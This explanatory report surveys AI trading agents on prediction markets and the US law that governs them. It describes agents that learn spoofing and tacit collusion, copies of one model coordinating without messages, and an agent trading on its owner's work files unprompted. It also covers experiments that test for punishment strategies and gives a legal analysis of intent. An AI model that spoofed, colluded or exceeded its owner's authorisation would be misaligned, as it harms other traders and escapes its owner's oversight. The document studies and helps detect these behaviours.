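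A language model's training data already includes descriptions of spoofing. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and a version of Claude Fable, could identify spoofing in trading records. The models scored between 75% and 84% on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

A model that knows about spoofing won't necessarily use it. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models ordinary tasks in a simulated order book, either buying cheaply or making a market, and saw no spoofing alerts. When they asked one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to design a spoofing strategy, it declined every time. Neither ordinary task was to earn as much as possible, so those tests don't show what the models would do under stronger pressure to profit.

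Luo and colleagues told models to maximise profit in a trading simulator. The three models with usable results placed more orders that broke the simulator's rules or exceeded the account's resources under this prompt than under one telling them to trade within the rules. The price paths also differed between prompts, so the instruction may not have caused the difference. The simulator has no order book, so the models couldn't have spoofed in it.

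A model that refuses an explicit request to spoof might still end up spoofing through a series of steps that can each look sensible. It could post a large bid for an apparently good reason, sell when the price rises, and cancel the bid because it no longer wants the contracts. Training on profit would reinforce the whole sequence. An owner can prevent this by letting the agent only accept existing offers, as in Prediction Arena, but then the agent can't work as a market maker.

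## Learning agents that collude without communicating

Trading programs can raise their profits by competing less hard with each other. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without any agreement or communication. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simple learning programs do this in a simulated market. Some collude by punishing a rival that trades too much, and others do so because they all learn the same mistake.

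### Why two traders gain by holding back

Suppose a Yes contract costs 50 cents and two traders, A and B, know it is worth 62 cents. Every 1,000 contracts they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price for all their contracts. The table shows their expected profits.

| | B buys 3,000 | B buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 3,000 | A $180, B $180 | A $150, B $200 |
| A buys 4,000 | A $200, B $150 | A $160, B $160 |

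Whatever B does, A makes more by buying 4,000 contracts than 3,000, and the same is true of B. If both buy 4,000, the price rises to 58 cents and each makes $160. If both buy only 3,000, the price rises to 56 cents and each makes $180. A's last 1,000 contracts are profitable for A, but they raise the price B pays.

In general, let g be the gap between an asset's true value and its usual price, and λ the rise in price per unit bought. With n informed traders, each buys g/((n + 1)λ) under competition and g/(2nλ) in a perfect cartel. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the first case to the second:

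Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the traders' actual profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the cartel's. In the example, profits of $175 each would give a Δ of 0.75.

### The simulated market

Each round of the simulation has a new asset that expires when the round ends, like a five-minute Bitcoin contract. Two learning agents know what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a third group ignores news and buys more when the price falls below the asset's usual value. A market maker sees the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders and sets a price, balancing the cost of holding the asset against the cost of mispricing it.

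Like Byrd's spoofing agent, each learning agent keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards. It chooses among 15 order sizes based on the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. It has no access to the other agent's orders. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and the agents took 20 million to 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy.

**Punishment.** When there is little random trading, agents can tell from the price whether somebody placed an unusually large order. They learned to place small orders after a calm round and large ones after the price had moved too far. To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order about 0.25% as large as an agent's usual one had no effect on average. When the order was 2.5% or more, both agents traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount regardless of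 its size, and then mostly returned to their usual trading.

Δ was about 0.75 in this market, and the agents made roughly 10% more than they would have under competition. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the agents, the extra profit disappeared.

The agents can learn this behaviour without understanding punishment. Early in training, while both agents choose at random, large orders earn the most. Both then favour large orders, profits fall, and the estimated value of large orders gradually drops. Eventually small orders look better after a calm round. Small orders keep the next round calm too, so the habit reinforces itself. Large orders still look best after a big price move, so the agents respond to one by placing large orders, which acts as the punishment.

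**Shared caution.** When random trading is heavy, an agent can infer little about the other agent from the price, but profits are again above the competitive level. Suppose an agent tries a large purchase just as the noise traders are buying. The price jumps and the agent loses heavily, so it lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and rarely tries one again. If the noise traders had been selling, the agent would have made a large profit, repeated the order and learned over time that it was less profitable than it first seemed. Bad luck therefore distorts an agent's estimates for longer than good luck does, and the effect is strongest for large orders. Both agents end up too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution.

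In this market, Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more for a single round. That agent made more money, the other lost some, and neither changed its behaviour afterwards.

| | Punishment | Shared caution |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little random trading and many investors who ignore news | Heavy random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
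| Effect of valuing future profits more | More collusion | Hardly any |
| Effect of more informed traders | Less collusion, from four traders up | Less collusion |

Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness by dividing the variance of the informed traders' orders by the variance of the random orders. In the earlier example, moving from competition to a cartel cuts informed buying from 8,000 contracts to 6,000, which lowers the measure by 44%. The price also stops six cents short of the true value instead of four, which makes it a less accurate estimate of the probability.

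In the low-noise market, nearly all of the agents' profit came from the investors who ignore news. With heavy noise, those investors bore about four-fifths of the losses and the noise traders bore the rest.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say in their paper that there is none. They define collusion by behaviour: traders make more than the competitive profit, and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating. They concede that shared caution may not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier work. The distinction matters in practice because they warn that limiting an agent's memory may prevent punishment but make the shared caution worse.

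These agents probably learn too slowly to pick this up from live trading. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract would take about 190 years to provide 20 million rounds. Developers would have to train the agents in a simulator, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. A strategy learned against a simulated rival might not work against a real one.

### Two agents selling the same asset

A second group of experiments uses agents that learn from far fewer rounds. Two agents each have to sell 100 shares in ten steps, and every sale lowers the price for both. It costs the pair least if each sells ten shares per step. But each agent gets a better price by selling before the other has pushed the price down, so when they compete, both sell too fast.

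Lillo and Macrì (2026) trained pairs of neural-network agents on this task in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, first released in 2024. When prices had almost no random movement, most pairs ended up with costs between the competitive and cooperative levels. With moderate random movement, this happened in only about half of the runs. In the others, one agent usually sold faster and gained at its partner's expense. Lillo and Macrì decline to call the result tacit collusion because they had no direct evidence that the agents punished each other.

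Some of the cooperation may have come from the setup. While exploring, the agents tried sales scattered around the even, cooperative schedule, and they traded one after the other within each step. When Lillo and Macrì centred exploration on the competitive schedule instead, the average result was still close to even selling. However, in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) made the agents trade simultaneously, spread exploration over all the permitted trades and let each agent's sales immediately worsen the other's price. Agents that knew only the time, the current price and their remaining shares then stayed close to the competitive result.

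Redesigning the network to give more weight to the current price made little difference. When the agents were given a record of earlier prices and their own earlier sales, most pairs had lower costs than under competition. Their costs were never as low as with even selling, even after up to 60,000 episodes of training. Earlier prices show whether the other agent sold heavily a moment ago or steadily all along, which can't be determined from a current price of $9.90 alone.

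Agents may beat a competitive benchmark without colluding. In the same paper, Koulouris and Campajola also trained agents that chose a complete schedule in advance, so they couldn't react to anything or punish anyone during an episode. In one version of the market, these agents beat the competitive benchmark too. Their schedules matched the competitive schedule for a slightly different market. When the researchers fixed one agent to that schedule, the other learned to copy it, although selling earlier should have paid better. The agents' low costs seem to have come from imperfect learning.

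### Is it collusion or a failure to learn?

Lillo and Macrì describe several earlier studies that explain apparent collusion in this way. In one, simple algorithms ended up cooperating because they stopped exploring too soon, while more sophisticated ones didn't cooperate. Another found high prices even among agents with no memory, which can't punish a rival for its earlier actions. Better agents should compete harder if this explanation is right, but may collude more if punishment is responsible.

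Koulouris and Campajola tested directly for punishment in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (October 2026). They trained ten pairs of agents with memory, and all ten had lower costs than under competition. They then trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average schedule. The new agent found a more profitable way to sell, so the original agents were not simply making the best reply to each other's schedules.

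Next, they forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that more profitable plan, then let both agents trade freely. The other agent responded by selling more in steps two to five, which lowered the price while the first still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 paired test cases, this response cost the deviating agent more than it had gained by deviating. The punishing agent's own costs hardly changed. Similar selling schedules would have saved it money and hurt its rival less, so the response is harder to explain as ordinary self-interest.

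Koulouris and Campajola propose two checks for future studies. The deviating agent must lose more from the punishment than it gained by deviating, and the change in the punisher's trading must be large enough to explain that loss. Both checks held here, but only for a single deviation in a market with two agents and practically no random price movement. The punishment amounted to well under one share per step, which real market noise would easily hide.

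They also found that similar deviations became more common until about episode 18,000 of training and then declined, which they interpret as deterrence starting to work. This is weaker evidence than the forced trades, because the agents were also exploring less and less over the same period.

### Language models that set prices

A language model can learn from its training text that price wars are expensive, rather than discovering it over millions of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers, with instructions to maximise their own seller's long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, seemingly in part to avoid price wars. Harmless-looking changes to the prompt's wording substantially changed how much more they charged.

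GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models could be either more or less likely to collude. A stronger model might be better at keeping a rival cooperative, or at spotting when it can undercut the rival without being punished. Sellers who post prices also differ from traders, who have to infer what others are doing from a noisy market.

A cautious-looking strategy also needs a control test. The small model that Tran and Yu trained on trading profits stuck to such a strategy even when it traded alone, so it wasn't responding to rivals.

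### Wide spreads on Kalshi and Polymarket

On an event exchange, the most likely colluders are market-making bots that keep the gap between bid and ask wide. Suppose two bots both value a contract at 50 cents, bid 47 and ask 53, and split 10,000 contracts a day evenly. Each makes $150 a day. If one moves to 48 and 52, it gets all the trades and makes $200. If the other then matches it, they make $100 each.

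Dou and colleagues' agents had to infer a rival's order from a noisy price, but in an order book everyone sees a better offer as soon as it appears. A bot that expects its rival to match its price within a second has almost nothing to gain by undercutting. Lillo and Macrì cite a study in which competing market-making programs learned to keep spreads above the competitive level, and another in which collusion depended on the tick size, the smallest price change the exchange allows.

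Newcomers limit this kind of collusion. Anyone who can profit by buying at 49 and selling at 51 can take business from both bots, so collusion should be easier to sustain in obscure contracts with few market makers.

A wide spread by itself is poor evidence of collusion, because market makers also widen spreads to protect themselves from better-informed traders. They often react to the same risk at the same time, as they did when they cut their offers in near-even rounds of the five-minute Bitcoin contract.

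### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same language model may trade alike without coordinating, as when nearly half of the active agents in DX Terminal Pro bought the same token within an hour. This similarity usually hurts the agents. In the example at the start of this section, 12 copies that each bought 1,000 contracts would push the price to 62 cents, and none would make a profit.

Copies of a model could also use their similarity to coordinate. Suppose traders A and B are the same model with the same prompt, and each realises that the other will probably make the same decision. Each then compares only the outcomes in which they choose alike, which are $180 each for buying 3,000 and $160 each for buying 4,000. Both would buy 3,000 without exchanging messages or threatening punishment. Forcing one copy to deviate might not reveal this coordination, because the other may have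 no plan to retaliate.

### What data would tell these apart

The best test would be an experiment like Rasooly and Rozzi's on Manifold. A researcher could post better bids and offers in randomly chosen contracts and watch how the market makers respond. If the researcher loses money to informed traders, the wide spreads were probably justified. If undercutting is profitable and the market makers don't react, they may have learned to be too cautious. If they only match the researcher's prices, that isn't evidence of collusion, because honest competitors do the same. But if they narrow their spreads until they make less than they would by ignoring the researcher, and widen them again once the researcher leaves, that looks like punishment.

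If the agents are copies of one model, the operator could rerun the same decision with one detail changed. Hiding the rivals' past orders would show whether the agent was responding to those orders. Dou and colleagues ran a similar test by hiding the previous price. Telling the agent that its rivals run on a different model would show whether it was relying on them to reason as it does.

None of the trading experiments described here used data from Kalshi or Polymarket. Polymarket's ledger wouldn't be enough to establish whether agents collude there, because it leaves out cancelled orders and doesn't show which model, if any, runs a wallet. An exchange that can link every order to a customer could search its records for retaliation. It would also have to ask customers which models they use, to distinguish collusion from copies of the same model making similar decisions.

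## What US law forbids and the problem of intent

US law treats event contracts as commodity derivatives, like wheat and oil futures. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs these markets, bans manipulation and spoofing, but most of its bans depend on what the trader intended or knew. The Act is therefore easy to apply to an owner who orders a bot to spoof, but hard to apply when the bot learned to spoof because it was rewarded only for profit.

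### What each rule requires

CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment, explains that most event contracts can count as swaps, a type of derivative that the Act covers. The main rules differ in the state of mind they require:

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing clause of the Act | "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" | Intent to cancel |
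| Closing-period clause of the Act | Disrupting trading just before the close | Intent or recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Manipulating a price, or trying to | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Using a "manipulative device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" | Intent or recklessness |
| Core Principle 3 | Exchanges may list only contracts "not readily susceptible to manipulation" | None |

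Specific intent means that the trader meant to produce a price that ordinary supply and demand would not have. To win a case of completed manipulation under Rule 180.2, the CFTC must also show that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial and that the trader caused it. Recklessness, which is easier to prove, means acting so carelessly that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. Rule 180.1 covers "intentional or reckless" conduct (Foley & Lardner, 2026), but CFTC guidance from 2013 says that recklessness is not enough for spoofing. Cancelling an order is legal if the trader was willing to have it filled when they placed it.

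### Three owners

Suppose a bot on Kalshi repeats the spoofing from the earlier example a hundred times, each time cancelling its decoy bid after selling at a better price.

If the owner told the bot to spoof, the owner had the intent and the bot was only a tool. In 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the spoofing clause. A programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software whose large orders would work like a decoy. A prompt asking a language model for decoy orders would be similar evidence.

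**The bot learned to spoof from profit alone.** The spoofing clause and Rule 180.2 probably don't cover this owner, who never intended to cancel the bids and may not know about them. The bot's intent can't stand in for the owner's, because the Act applies to people and organisations. Byrd's spoofing agent had only a table of estimated rewards. A language model might write out a plan to post a bid and cancel it, but the plan wouldn't show what its owner wanted.

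Rule 180.1 covers reckless conduct, so it might apply to the owner of an agent that spoofs even if the owner did not intend it to. The CFTC has used the rule against alleged spoofers before, including in its 2015 case against the trader Igor Oystacher and his firm, 3Red Trading. Whether the owner was reckless would depend on how obvious the risk was. A professional firm would have trouble denying recklessness if it had trained an agent on profit against easily fooled bots, let it cancel orders freely and never checked what it did. A customer who told a rented agent to make money would be harder to call reckless.

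A high cancellation rate alone wouldn't prove much, since honest market makers also cancel many orders. Large bids that repeatedly disappear seconds after a sale are much more suspicious. An owner who understood this pattern and restarted the bot the next morning would almost certainly be reckless. A court might also infer that the owner intended to cancel the bids, even though the owner didn't choose any particular order.

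The difference between the last two cases gives owners a reason not to look at their bots' orders. But under the doctrine of wilful blindness, as the Supreme Court described it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The doctrine wouldn't apply to an owner who had never thought about spoofing.

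### Is there a gap?

The legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher argues in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that the law ties liability to a state of mind that algorithms can't have. The intent of the person behind an algorithm is also often very hard to prove, so the law deters manipulation less than it should. Yavar Bathaee makes a related argument in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), and would make liability depend partly on how transparent a system is and how closely people supervise it.

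One reply is that Rule 180.1 already covers reckless owners. Another is that CFTC Rule 166.3 requires registered firms, such as brokers, to supervise their business diligently, so the CFTC can punish poor supervision without proving that anyone intended to manipulate a price. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded regulated firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI. Exchanges can also discipline customers under their own rules, which may not require intent.

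These replies are fairly convincing when the trader is a professional firm on a registered exchange. They are weaker when it is someone trading their own money at home, who usually has no duty to register and so no duty under Rule 166.3. They also don't cover an owner who tested a bot carefully and still missed the spoofing. Punishing that owner seems unfair, but the other traders lost just as much money. Making the owner give back the profit would remove the reward, but it might not compensate the victims. In Byrd's simulation, they lost far more than the agent gained.

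US law covers tacit collusion even less. Agents that hold back from competing without communicating post no false orders, and the main US ban on price-fixing requires an agreement. An owner who noticed the pattern and let it continue might not be breaking any law.

### Traders who controlled the event

The CFTC's first manipulation case over a prediction market involved former congressman George Santos. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), Santos bought Yes on a contract about whether he would attend the president's speech on February 24, 2026, then asked on X what suit to wear. The price rose, and he sold everything at a profit.

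The next day, Santos posted a video insisting that he would attend. About 40 minutes later, he began buying No contracts. On the day of the speech, he wrote that he was watching from an airport, and he sold the contracts at a profit.

Insider-trading law didn't apply, because Santos couldn't misappropriate information about his own plans. The CFTC instead used Rule 180.1, finding that he had traded on an event he could influence, acted to affect the price and misled the public. He settled, so no court ruled on this theory. It is unclear whether the CFTC would have won if he had bought Yes, said nothing and attended.

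Santos agreed to return about $17,500 in profit, pay an equal penalty and stop trading on CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. If those payments were the only cost, the scheme would make money on average whenever the chance of getting caught was below 50%. Kalshi also banned him for life and fined him $71,356, according to WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. Adding that fine lowers the break-even chance to about 16%.

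Other cases have involved inside information. The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026) reports that Gabriel Perez allegedly read President Trump's speeches about an hour early and bet on which words he would say. Perez had to return $107,539 and pay a $65,000 fine. With those amounts, such trades would break even on average if the chance of being caught were 62%. The CFTC also sued a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, who allegedly used internal data to bet on the company's search rankings. A language-model agent with access to its owner's work files could make the same kind of trade without being told to, which would again raise the question of what the owner knew.

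The CFTC doesn't appear to have brought a spoofing case over event contracts, but it still pursues spoofing in other markets. In May 2026, a trader agreed to pay $200,000 over alleged spoofing in Treasury futures, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

### What the exchanges' own rules add

Kalshi and Polymarket both let programs trade through a public interface, so using a bot isn't itself a violation. Registered exchanges, which include Kalshi and Polymarket's US platform, must have and enforce rules against abusive trading.

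Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z), which Akin Gump quotes in full, bans trading by anyone with any influence on the event, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". The rule doesn't require intent, deception or even an attempt to use the influence. Kalshi has applied it to political candidates who bet on their own races, including one for governor of California, whom it fined $2,246 and suspended for five years.

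Read literally, the rule would stop every voter from trading on an election, so Kalshi presumably doesn't enforce it that way. But its breadth makes it useful against agents. If an agent can email the company whose announcement will decide a contract, Kalshi could argue that the agent's owner has indirect influence and shouldn't be trading, without having to show that the owner knew about any email.

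Polymarket also acts against users for what they do outside the market. For example, it banned the accounts involved in the threats against the journalist Emanuel Fabian. But an exchange can only ban the accounts it finds, and on Polymarket's international platform the owner of a banned account can open another wallet.

### What the CFTC did in 2026

On March 12, 2026, the CFTC's market-oversight staff issued Advisory 26-08, which reminded exchanges of their existing duties under Core Principle 3 and warned that contracts decided by one person or a small group may be easier to manipulate. The staff also encouraged exchanges to settle contracts using official government reports or sports-league data instead of a "consensus of yet-to-be-determined" sources, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

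That advice would help with a contract like the one on the Epstein note, which depended on what counted as credible reporting. It wouldn't have protected the Paris temperature contract, which already used an official weather station. An official source also doesn't remove the risk in contracts on asset prices, because traders can move the price of the asset. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* argues that such contracts raise the concern behind Core Principle 3. Kalshi now lists fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver, so this is a question for a registered US exchange as well as for Polymarket.

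Contracts whose outcomes a few people can decide are common. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's data on Polymarket up to March 2026, individual politicians or institutions decided about 74% of political markets. These drew only about 45% of the money in political markets, because elections attract much larger bets.

In its March request for comment, the CFTC asked how it should treat events that one person controls, and whether traders might move a prediction market to influence another market, or the reverse. It also asked whether all event contracts fit the Act's definition of an "excluded commodity". Part of that definition covers events "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. Santos controlled his own attendance, so that part wouldn't cover a contract on it, though other parts might.

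Exchanges do much of the checking themselves. They can list a contract as little as one business day after certifying that it follows the rules. They certified about 1,600 contracts in 2025, up from an average of five a year from 2006 to 2020. In September 2026, the CFTC told exchanges to address the risk of manipulation before listing contracts on what someone will say or which events they will attend, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. In November, the CFTC warned Kalshi of possible charges over its contract filings. Kalshi called the matter a "procedural error", according to *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* (Wilkins, 2026).

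The year's main rule, which the CFTC approved on December 4, governs which contracts exchanges may list. It sets up a two-step review of contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). The CFTC first asks whether a contract's settlement depends on one of these activities, and then whether the contract is against the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. A separate proposal from December 3 would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of credit cards.

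Another new rule, which may matter more for bots, requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. This should make it easier to trace suspicious orders to a person, but investigators would still need the bot's prompts, training records and logs to judge what that person intended.

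### Offshore trading

Exchanges that accept US customers must register with the CFTC, as JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* explains. The Act's spoofing and closing-period clauses apply only to trading on registered exchanges, so they don't extend to Polymarket's international platform. A bot run from Singapore that spoofed other foreign traders on that platform would probably break neither clause.

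Rule 180.1 is broader because it covers swaps and ordinary commodities as well as trading on registered exchanges. The CFTC treats Bitcoin as a commodity, so it might argue that someone who pushed its price on Binance also distorted the US market. But the Act's swap rules generally apply abroad only when the activity has a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce, or when someone is evading the rules. Even with a good legal case, the CFTC would have to identify the owner of an anonymous wallet and collect money from someone in another country.

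US law applies to Americans who trade on Polymarket. The CFTC and federal prosecutors have charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, with using classified information to bet on the platform that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be removed. Van Dyke asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges, and Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet* reports that a judge let the CFTC argue against the request. Other countries' laws can also apply, as in the French police investigation of the Paris thermometer.
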